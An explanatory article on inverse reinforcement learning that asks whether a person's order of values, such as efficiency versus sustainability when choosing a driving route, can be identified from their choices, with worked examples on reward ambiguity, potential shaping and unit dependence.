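# Inferring a person's ranked values from their choices: the identifiability problem in inverse reinforcement learning

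## Inverse reinforcement learning and three meanings of ranked values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Researchers have used it to study animal behaviour, train robots from demonstrations and estimate drivers' preferences. An IRL method produces a reward function, a rule that gives each step a number for how good it is for the person. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour. People who only want to predict the behaviour can often ignore this, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the person ranks values such as safety and speed, because two reward functions that fit equally well may rank different values first.

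### A drive home as a decision process

A woman drives home from work every evening, choosing the next stretch of road at each junction. The standard model for such a chain of choices is the Markov decision process. Its states are the situations she can be in (here, the stretches of road), and its actions are the moves open to her in each. A transition function gives the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. If turning left always takes her onto the left-hand road, that chance is 1. If there is a drawbridge that is sometimes up, the same turn can lead to two different states. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on the route that brought her there.

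The reward function, written R(s, a, s′), gives a number to each step from state s by action a to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. The worth of a whole drive is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

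A policy specifies which action she takes in each state, or with what probability. It is optimal if it picks only actions with the highest expected sum from that point on. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, while IRL tries to infer the reward function from the policy or from a record of drives.

To go backwards like this, an observer has to assume some link between what the driver wants and what she does. That link is the behavioural model. The simplest one takes her policy to be optimal, which is often too generous, since people make mistakes and have limited information. A common alternative treats her as Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better actions more often, with probability

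P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to her, Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted sum if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, and β says how sharply she responds to differences. If one of two turns is worth 1 more than the other, a driver with β = 1 takes it about 73 per cent of the time, and a driver with β = 3 about 95 per cent.

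### Where the question came from

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) reproduce his statement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. An observer has a record of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, along with its sensory inputs if needed and a model of the environment if available. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This wording assumes that the agent is optimising something and that one reward function describes it.

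Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, then built three methods. Two need the whole policy. One of these handles a finite table of states, and the other handles state spaces that may be infinite, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The third method needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what an observer would have. In every case, a large set of reward functions made the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among them, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy most outperformed the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. This heuristic yields a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but nothing in the driver's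 behaviour favours that answer over the other candidates.

Economists had been working on an older form of the problem, called revealed preference. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one, the economist infers that she likes it at least as well as the other. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the statistical branch of this work from Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of single choices to Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices, eleven years before Russell's abstract. They find that the two fields began separately but arrived at much the same mathematics.

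Choices over time are harder to interpret than purchases. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the problem in decision theory of finding out which events a person prefers and by how much. They point out that studies of customers usually deal with static choices, while IRL deals with someone acting in a changing environment. Unlike a jar that a shopper wants for itself, a left turn may be worth taking only because of the road it leads to, so the observer has to work out how much of its appeal lies in the turn and how much in what follows.

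### Identifiable, or just short of data

An observer who has watched the driver for three evenings may not know what she does when it rains, but will learn this by watching for more evenings. Even knowing her entire policy, in every state and without error, would not tell the observer which reward function she has. If she drives optimally under her true reward function, she also drives optimally under a copy in which every number is twice as large. Her driving is optimal even under a reward function that gives zero to everything, since every drive is then equally good.

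A reward function is identifiable when ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable when such data would only narrow it to a set. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this precise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by treating the behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), an observer who sees only the policy cannot tell R₁ from R₂.

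Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that computing an optimal policy requires only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Similarly, an order of values is identifiable if every reward function that fits the ideal data yields the same order, even if the reward function itself stays unknown. For instance, doubling all the rewards changes the numbers but not the order. So success at predicting the behaviour, recovering the reward or recovering the order of values does not guarantee success at another of these tasks.

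### From one number to several values

A reward function alone contains no values in the everyday sense. It may give a road −3 without showing whether the penalty is for danger, delay or fumes. To speak of values, an observer needs a list of them and a way to measure each. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value a function that scores how far an option serves it. Together these functions form the value grounding.

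Their running example is a choice between two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through the city centre, where congestion wastes fuel. Route 2 takes the highway, which is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel consumption, so scores closer to zero are better.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
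| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The example fits into a Markov decision process because each stretch of road has its own travel time and fuel cost, and a route's score on a value is the sum over its stretches.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society grounds a value in roughly the same way but that people differ in how much each value matters to them. They admit that the assumption can fail. For example, one person may understand fairness as balanced give and take, while another understands it as an equal share of the work. They could rank fairness equally high and still behave differently, and an observer who used a single grounding for both would misread at least one of them.

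### Three things a ranking can be

The claim that the driver ranks efficiency above sustainability may be about value weights, the numbers each value is multiplied by before the values are added up. With weight 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, route 1 totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and route 2 totals 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. The driver therefore still takes route 2, the greener one, because it scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, or 0.6 after weighting, but 0.8 higher on sustainability. Under this reading, a large enough gain on a lower-ranked value always makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

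The order of the weights depends on the units of measurement. If someone records fuel in units four times as large, the sustainability scores become −0.5 and −0.3. To keep the driver's totals the same, the weight on sustainability must rise from 1 to 4, which exceeds the 2 on efficiency, even though nothing about the driver has changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weighted sums need careful interpretation for this reason. Saying that efficiency has the larger weight means little unless the units are also stated.

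A second reading makes the ranking a strict lexicographic order, in which a lower-ranked value matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. A driver who ranks efficiency first compares the routes on efficiency alone and takes route 1, because −1.8 is better than −2.1. No fuel saving, however large, would change her choice. Some models of artificial agents that reason about values apply them hierarchically in this way, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish their own weighted model from these. Changing the units does not affect a lexicographic order, because it never changes which of two routes is faster.

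The strict order is an unrealistic description of a person, though. Travel times hardly ever tie exactly, so a driver who followed it would almost never consider fuel. The third meaning, a lexicographic order with thresholds, avoids this problem. The threshold for a value is the smallest difference that the person does not treat as a tie. If the driver puts efficiency first with a threshold of 0.5, the gap of 0.3 between the routes counts as a tie, so she chooses by sustainability and takes route 2. With a threshold of 0.2, the gap no longer counts as a tie, and she takes route 1.

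The repair has a drawback that appears when we add a third route. This route is a little slower and a little greener than the highway, scoring −2.4 on efficiency and −1.1 on sustainability. The table shows the choice from each pair of routes under four rules.

| Rule | Route 1 or 2 | Route 2 or 3 | Route 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict order, efficiency first | 1 | 2 | 1 |
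| Strict order, sustainability first | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficiency first, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The choices in the last row form a cycle. The driver takes route 2 over route 1 and route 3 over route 2, but route 1 over route 3, because she ignores each small delay on its own but notices the two combined. No assignment of a single total to each route can reproduce this pattern, so an IRL method that looks for such totals will miss it, however much data it has.

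Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that a weighted sum can represent the outcome of human deliberation precisely enough for an artificial agent to use, and they leave testing this in real settings to later work. They do not claim that people add up weighted scores in their heads. Likewise, the two lexicographic readings each describe a pattern of choices, which a person may produce by some other process.

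### Why the order is worth having

Many uses of IRL do not require knowing a person's true preferences. Skalse and Abate note that a system built to imitate someone does not need them, provided that the inferred preferences help it imitate. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which a team trained a route model with 360 million parameters on 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The team did not need to know whether a given traveller puts safety above speed to achieve this.

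The order matters when the situation changes. The first, third and fourth drivers in the table all take route 2 over route 1, but if route 3 opens, the driver with weights stays on the highway while the other two switch. An adviser who knew only their past choices would have no grounds for advising them differently. Economists also rely on inferred preferences to predict what people will do when the situation changes. In Rawat and Rust's example, Denmark had long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences, simulated the alternatives, and found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such forecasts depend on inferring the preferences correctly, and a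 reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can mislead in another.

An order of values can also explain a driver's choice of route. "This way is slower, but you care about fuel once the delay is small" gives a reason that the driver can reject if it is wrong, while "You usually go this way" only describes a habit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider the lack of such reasons a weakness of systems that only copy behaviour.

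A wrong ranking matters most when a system has to settle a conflict between values on someone's behalf. Suppose the highway closes while the driver is in a meeting, and her car must choose between a fast detour and a clean one. She has never faced this choice, so the car has no past decision to copy. If it has ranked her values wrongly, it may take the wrong detour even though it predicted every earlier trip correctly, and she could not have detected the error from those predictions.

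## Proofs that many rewards fit the same behaviour

More data might not have prevented the car's mistake. Suppose an observer has unlimited records of the driver's choices and knows for certain the rule that turns her rewards into choices, though no real observer has either advantage. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the observer can learn her policy and the transition function from these records if she keeps returning to every junction and occasionally tries every turn. The share of visits on which she turns left settles at her true probability of turning left, and counting where each turn leads gives the transition function in the same way. If the observer also knows her discount factor, the remaining mathematical question is which reward functions produce exactly this policy in these surroundings.

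### A driver who never errs

Ng and Russell answered the question in 2000 for a person whose every choice is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition compactly. Let the reward depend only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. For each action a, let P_a be a table whose rows give the chances of moving from each state to every other. Build a similar table P_π for the policy π by taking, for each state, the row of the action that π chooses there. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

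(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in each state separately.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, the discounted sum of rewards that the driver expects from each state if she follows her policy. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if she follows her policy, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state if she takes action a once and then returns to her policy. So the condition holds when no single departure from the policy would make her better off.

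The zero reward always passes this test, because both products are then zero and 0 ≥ 0. A reward that equals the same constant c in every state also passes, because each state is then worth c/(1 − γ) under every policy.

Many less trivial reward functions also fit. Suppose the driver comes to a fork where left leads to a coast road and right to a hill road, and she stays for good on whichever road she takes. Going left is optimal whenever R(coast) ≥ R(hill), whatever the reward for the fork itself, so half of all possible reward functions fit her choice. She may love the coast and be indifferent to the hills, or dread the hills and be indifferent to the coast.

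Amin and Singh classify this ambiguity by whether more experiments could remove it. Rescaling all rewards, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change behaviour in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They include the zero reward, which represents indifference, in the same category. An algorithm need not recognise it, they argue, because one that always did would also label as indifferent anyone with a definite goal who behaved the same way.

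Their other category, experimental unidentifiability, covers reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, though not in the one observed. The reward for the fork is an example, since it would matter if the driver could park there. Observations from other environments can reduce this ambiguity.

### Counting what a noisy policy leaves open

A driver who sometimes takes the worse turn gives the observer more to work with, provided that the observer knows how her errors depend on her rewards. The Boltzmann-rational driver weighs each turn as though she will choose perfectly from then on. A second common model, maximum causal entropy, drops that optimistic assumption. In this model she chooses her policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of

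R(s, a, s′) + αH(π(s)),

where the entropy H is larger the more evenly she spreads her choices in a state, and α sets how much the spread counts. Her policy then follows the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β and with a Q that allows for the noise in her later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly quicker unless the traveller misses a connection. A perfect traveller might take the quicker one, while a traveller who knows that she makes mistakes has reason to prefer the direct train.

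Economists arrive at the same formula without assuming that people want variety. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always picks what is best for her at that moment, but temporary influences that the observer cannot see change which option is best from day to day. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scales the same reward function produces the same policy under both accounts, so no record of states and actions can show which account is right.

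Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward function such a policy leaves undetermined. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward function on state-action pairs contains |S||A| numbers. The policy also has |S||A| probabilities, but those in each state must add up to 1, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are free. The difference is |S|, or one undetermined number per state. For ten junctions with three turns each, the observer has 20 free probabilities from which to infer 30 rewards, so ten numbers remain undetermined.

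A short derivation identifies these ten numbers. Write V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) for the worth of being in state s, allowing for noise. Taking logarithms of the policy gives

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

By definition, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next state, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E stands for the average over possible next states. Substituting and rearranging gives

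R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities, but V is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that V can assign any number to each state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward function, and the observed policy is the maximum-causal-entropy policy for it. Every reward function that fits the policy comes from some choice of V.

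What the policy does settle is how actions compare within a state. Subtracting the logarithm for one action from that for another removes V(s) and leaves

α log(π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

So the policy determines how much better one turn looks than another, but Kang points out that it does not show how much of that advantage is immediate.

### A means or an end

The same freedom has an older description. In 1999 Ng and two colleagues introduced potential shaping, a way of moving reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace R by

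R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole drive, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After t steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γ^tΦ(s_t) remain, and discounting shrinks the latter towards zero. So G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The same amount is subtracted from the return of every drive with the same starting point, so the best drive is still the best.

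Shaping also leaves noisy choices unchanged, because it lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s and so preserves the differences between actions. The free numbers that Cao and colleagues found are equivalent to these potentials, because two candidates for V, V₁ and V₂, give reward functions that differ by shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for their own models, that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity when the reward depends on the state and action.

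For example, a school-leaver can take a job worth 8 to her in total, or enrol on a course. Once enrolled, she can finish and receive a degree one step later, or drop out. She gets nothing from enrolling and 10 from the degree, and her discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the course is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the job. If being enrolled is given a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero, the reward for enrolling rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the rewards for finishing and dropping out each fall by 10. The table shows this case and two other potentials.

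| What she wants | Enrolling | Finishing | Dropping out | Worth of the course at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The degree (potential 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Some of each (potential 5) | 4.5 | 5 | −5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Enrolment (potential 10) | 9 | 0 | −10 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Enrolment, despite the degree (potential 20) | 18 | −10 | −20 | 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

In every row the course is worth 1 more than the job, and finishing is worth 10 more than dropping out. In all four cases, a school-leaver who chooses perfectly will enrol and finish, and one who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 will enrol 73 per cent of the time. However many of her choices the observer sees, they cannot reveal whether she studies as a means to the degree or gets the degree as a by-product of studying.

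The person who values enrolment is indistinguishable from the person who values the degree only if her rewards include a penalty for dropping out. If she valued enrolment at 9 and were indifferent to everything afterwards, she would not mind whether she finished, and an observer would soon notice how often she left. The penalty means that she hates to quit, which is an ordinary motive, and nothing in her choices is evidence against it.

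### Outcomes that nobody chose

The count of one free number per state applies when the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on what happens next, even more rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter can book a shared ride home, and the car that arrives is equally likely to be a fast one with hard seats or a slow one with soft seats. She cannot choose which, and the rest of her evening is the same either way. Suppose also that the bus is worth 4 to her.

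| What she cares about | Fast ride | Comfortable ride | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Comfort | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Her decision depends only on the average, so in each case booking the ride is better than the bus by 1. A person who wants only speed therefore makes the same bookings as one who wants only comfort, and the observer cannot tell from them which value ranks first.

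Skalse and Abate call the general operation S′-redistribution, after S′, the random next state. Two reward functions differ by it if, for every state and action, they have the same expected reward:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)].

Raising the reward for one outcome therefore requires lowering it for another, by an amount that depends on how likely each outcome is. If an outcome never occurs, its reward can be anything. For example, if no ride is ever both fast and comfortable, an observer can assign such a ride a reward of a million or minus a million and still fit the behaviour equally well.

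A reward function R(s, a, s′) for ten junctions and three turns can have 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 entries, while the policy has only 20 free probabilities. Cao and colleagues average the reward over outcomes before counting, which is harmless while the transition probabilities stay fixed but obscures the size of this gap.

### What each decision rule leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only ways to change the reward without changing a noisy chooser's behaviour. Two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if these two transformations can turn one into the other. The same holds for maximum causal entropy policies. Skalse and Abate published an earlier version of this work in 2023 with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell.

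Doubling every reward is not on the list because it changes how a Boltzmann-rational driver behaves, although it makes no difference to a perfect chooser. With β = 1, doubling turns an advantage of 1 into an advantage of 2, so the driver takes the better turn 88 per cent of the time instead of 73. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale of her rewards from how often she takes the better turn.

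For optimal behaviour, the theorem allows far more. Suppose that the observer sees every action that is optimal in each state, including ties. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions then fit the same observations if and only if they differ by what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. To make one, choose any number ψ(s) as the new worth of each state. Then set the new reward R₂ so that

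E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the rest. An action that was not optimal has to fall short, but it can fall short by a hair or by a mile.

An observer therefore learns more from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose three roads lead home, and their total worth to the driver is 10, 9 and 0. If she never errs, she takes the road worth 10 every evening. She would do the same if the values of the other two were swapped, so the observer cannot tell her second choice from her third. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the best road on 73 per cent of evenings, the second on 27 per cent and the third on 0.003 per cent. From these frequencies, the observer can rank the roads and infer how much more she values one than another.

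This example relies heavily on unlimited data. At a chance of 0.003 per cent, the person would take the third road about one evening in 30,000, or once in 80 years. A real observer would see that the third road is bad but could not measure how bad.

The extra information in the driver's mistakes comes from the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer, by exactly the amount in the formula. If she instead picked a wrong road at random on one evening in ten, regardless of how bad it was, an observer could not tell from her mistakes which road was worth 9 and which was worth 0. An observer who has the wrong formula will draw the wrong conclusions from the same mistakes.

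Skalse and Abate show that, with perfect choosers, some pair of reward functions always has the same optimal actions but ranks other policies differently, unless there is only one state with only two actions. Particular rewards can be exceptions. If a single choice has three options and the observer learns that two of them tie for best, the third must be the worst. But a driver with two equally good roads may always take the left one out of habit, and an observer who sees only the road she takes cannot tell whether the right one is just as good or worse. Skalse and Abate prove that in this case the observer cannot be sure even of the full set of optimal policies.

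### The reward that copies the policy

Return to the formula R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] and set every V to zero. What remains is

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s),

so that an action's reward is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, multiplied by α. With α = 1, a turn that the driver takes 73 per cent of the time gets −0.31, and one that she takes 27 per cent of the time gets −1.31. To check that this works, suppose for a moment that the future is worth nothing to her. She then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(log π(a | s)), which is π(a | s). These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the worth of every state is indeed zero and she has no reason to look ahead.

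Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits perfectly, but it equals the true reward only by coincidence. In their derivation, it equals the true reward plus the discounted value V of the next state minus the value of the present one, which is potential shaping with V as the potential. The estimate of how much the driver likes the present turn therefore includes everything she hopes for later. If she turns left because dinner is waiting at home, the estimate makes it look as if she enjoys turning left.

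The recipe works for any policy that gives every action some chance, including one generated at random. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann-rational model can also reproduce all such policies, though the reward then needs a correction for the future, because that model values a state by its best action. For a person who always chooses perfectly, a cruder reward works, close to one that Cao and colleagues describe. It gives her 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for everything else. If any reward function is allowed, a perfect fit is therefore guaranteed before the observer sees any choices, so the fit is no evidence that the reward is right, or even that the person is pursuing anything.

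*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a standard form of IRL, when it searches only among rewards of the form α log π, is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. The equivalence holds both for a finite set of demonstrations and in the limit of unlimited data. An observer who infers such a reward therefore learns no more than they would by copying the behaviour. IRL can add structure from outside the data, such as the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of a few known features.

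Some methods unintentionally come close to the log-policy reward. Cao and colleagues argue that a well-known family of maximum-entropy methods implicitly assumes that the chance of an action depends only on its immediate reward, which means the person is myopic. This assumption does not harm predictions of what she does next in the same environment, because some myopic reward always fits, but it matters when someone reads the inferred reward as a description of what she wants.

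### Ranking policies without ranking values

This ambiguity is harmless for many practical purposes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the observer uses the right model, then all the reward functions that fit her behaviour rank all policies alike in that environment. This is because those reward functions differ only by potential shaping, which subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected sum, and S′-redistribution, which leaves every expected sum unchanged. Conversely, two reward functions rank all policies alike only if they differ by these operations and a positive change of scale.

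This guarantee is strong enough that an assistant could pick any of the fitting reward functions, plan with it, and end up with a policy as good for the person as one planned from her true rewards. If the best policy were impractical, the assistant could still choose correctly among the others. Skalse and Abate express the same result using a distance between reward functions, defined so that a small distance means low worst-case regret, which is how much the person loses by her true rewards. Under the noisy models, the distance between any two fitting reward functions is zero. When the person behaves optimally, fitting reward functions agree on the best policies but can disagree widely about the rest, and Skalse and Abate expect the largest distance to be considerable in most cases. The guarantee for noisy choosers no longer holds if the environment changes or the model of the person's choices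 is wrong.

Even where this guarantee holds, it applies only to policies. The school-leaver has three plans. Enrolling and finishing is worth 9, the job is worth 8, and enrolling and dropping out is worth 0. These totals are the same in all four rows of her table, so an observer can recover her ranking of the plans. Now suppose that being a student serves the value of learning and that holding a degree serves the value of social standing. If she wants the degree, she puts standing first and gives no weight to learning, and if she wants enrolment, the reverse is true. The observer can therefore know exactly how she ranks her plans without knowing which value she puts first. The same is true of the commuter, with speed and comfort in place of standing and learning.

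Economists often supply the missing number per state by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known in advance. Kang describes this as a normalisation that leaves the model free to represent any preferences. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits perfectly. In the school-leaver's case, take the job's 8 as known. If the economist also assumes that dropping out has a reward of zero, the calculation gives 10 for the degree and zero for enrolling. If the economist instead assumes that finishing has a reward of zero, it gives 9 for enrolling and zero for the degree. Both assumptions rank her plans correctly, but the choice between them determines whether the degree or enrolling ranks higher among her values.

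## When choices reveal the order of a person's values

The observer could not identify the school-leaver's values because any reward could be attached to any step, including a penalty for quitting. The observer loses this freedom when the value groundings, meaning the scores each step earns on each value, are known. Suppose that enrolling scores 1 on learning, finishing scores 1 on standing, and all other scores are 0, and that her reward is a weighted sum of the two values. A school-leaver who cares only about learning then has no reason to prefer finishing to dropping out. If she reliably finishes, she must give some weight to standing.

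Her finishing does not show whether she values standing more than learning, because dropping out would not have given her any more learning. To compare the weights of two values, an observer needs choices in which the person gives up some of one to get more of the other.

### What one choice shows

The driver faces such a choice between route 1, through the city centre, and route 2, the highway. Let w_E and w_S be her weights on efficiency and sustainability, both positive. If she makes no mistakes, she takes route 2 when its total is higher than route 1's:

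−2.1w_E − 1.2w_S > −1.8w_E − 2.0w_S,

which simplifies to 0.8w_S > 0.3w_E, or w_E/w_S < 8/3. Weights of 2 and 1 satisfy this condition, and so do weights of 1 and 2. Her choice therefore fits either order.

The choice also fits two drivers who do not add up weighted scores. One puts sustainability strictly first, and the other puts efficiency first but has a threshold above 0.3. The choice rules out little except a driver who cares a great deal about small time savings.

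The driver gains 8/3, or about 2.67, units of sustainability for each unit of efficiency she gives up by moving from route 1 to route 2. If she accepts this exchange rate, her ratio w_E/w_S is below 8/3, and if she refuses, it is above. Other pairs of routes have different rates. The table shows what a driver with weights 2 and 1 does with the three routes from the earlier example.

| Pair of routes | Efficiency lost on the greener route | Sustainability gained | Exchange rate | Her choice | Ratio w_E/w_S |
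|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.67 | Route 2 (greener) | Below 2.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | Route 2 (faster) | Above 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Route 1 (faster) | Above 1.5 |

Together, the three choices place the ratio between 1.5 and 2.67. The whole range is above 1, so efficiency has the larger weight, provided she uses weights at all and the units stay the same.

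Her choice between routes 1 and 3 would reveal the order of her values, but she has to make it only when the highway is closed. When all three routes are open, she takes route 2, which shows only that the ratio lies between 0.33 and 2.67. An observer could therefore watch her for years without learning the order, then learn it on one evening when roadworks close the highway.

An observer who could design the choice would offer an exchange rate of exactly 1, such as a road that is 0.5 slower and 0.5 greener. A driver who refuses it gives efficiency the larger weight, and one who accepts it gives sustainability the larger weight. Other rates can also work. A driver whose ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight is 2 will refuse any rate between 1 and 2, which shows that her ratio is above 1. For a driver with a ratio of 1.05, the rate has to fall between 1 and 1.05. A road network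 has a finite number of routes, and it may not contain two routes with a suitable exchange rate between them. If it doesn't, even unlimited records of errorless driving can't identify the order.

With more values, each choice still gives one inequality. If the driver takes a road that is 0.2 slower, 0.1 greener and 0.3 safer than the alternative, then 0.1 times her weight on sustainability plus 0.3 times her weight on safety exceeds 0.2 times her weight on efficiency. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and the observer knows the driver's ranking once every set of weights that satisfies all the inequalities gives the same one.

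A driver who makes mistakes gives away more, as she did in the previous section. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and weights 2 and 1, route 2 is worth 0.2 more to her than route 1, and she takes it 55 per cent of the time. It is worth 0.5 more than route 3, and she takes it over that route 62 per cent of the time. An observer can work backwards from these frequencies to the differences in worth:

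0.8w_S − 0.3w_E = 0.2
0.3w_E − 0.1w_S = 0.5

Adding the equations gives 0.7w_S = 0.7, so w_S = 1 and w_E = 2. The two pairs of routes determine the ratio exactly, although neither pair has an exchange rate between 1 and 2. The observer does not need to know β, because it multiplies both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. But the result depends on the formula being right and on enough repeated choices to tell 55 per cent from 50.

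### The larger weight depends on the units

As the earlier change of fuel units showed, rescaling a value can reverse the order of the weights without changing any choice. If the observer divides all the sustainability scores by 3, weights of 2 and 1 become 2 and 3, and the range for their ratio changes from between 1.5 and 2.67 to between 0.5 and 0.89. The test pair also changes, because an exchange rate of 1 in the new units was 3 in the old ones.

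So an observer can recover the exact ratio of the weights and still not know which value she ranks first, unless something other than her choices fixes the units. Making the weights add up to 1 does not help, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this when they treat weights of 2 and 1 as equivalent to 2/3 and 1/3. It fixes the overall scale of the weights, but in the new units the same driver has weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

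Money could serve as a common unit. If an hour and a litre of fuel each have a price, the observer can express both scores in pounds. A ratio above 1 then means that the driver values a pound's worth of time more than a pound's worth of fuel. This claim is definite, but it depends on the prices. If fuel became twice as expensive, her ranking could reverse even if she would still give up the same amount of time to save a litre.

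Another method multiplies each value's weight by the range of its scores across the available routes. Among the three routes, efficiency varies by 0.6 and sustainability by 0.9, so the products are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for efficiency and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for sustainability. The difference between the slowest and fastest routes therefore matters more to her than the difference between the dirtiest and cleanest. Changing the units no longer affects the ranking, because dividing the scores by 3 also divides the range by 3. However, the ranking now depends on which routes are available. If route 3 closes, the ranges shrink to 0.3 and 0.8, the products become 0.6 and 0.8, and sustainability comes first.

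An observer has to decide what "more important" means before choosing between these methods. Using the ranges shows whether the driver would rather have the fastest road or the cleanest one, while using the prices shows whether she would pay more than the going rate to save an hour.

Comparisons between people do not depend on the units. If a neighbour has weights of 1 and 1, the driver's ratio of efficiency to sustainability is twice the neighbour's. After the change of units, their ratios are 2/3 and 1/3, and hers is still twice as large. The observer can therefore say that she cares more about efficiency, relative to sustainability, than the neighbour does. This requires both of them to ground the two values in the same way, which is why the shared grounding that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume is useful.

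### Values that rise and fall together

Some records contain no trade-offs between values. For example, congestion might cause all the differences between a town's routes, so that every loss of 0.1 in efficiency comes with a loss of 0.2 in sustainability. The fastest road is then always the cleanest, and a driver who makes no errors takes it whatever positive weights they give to efficiency and sustainability.

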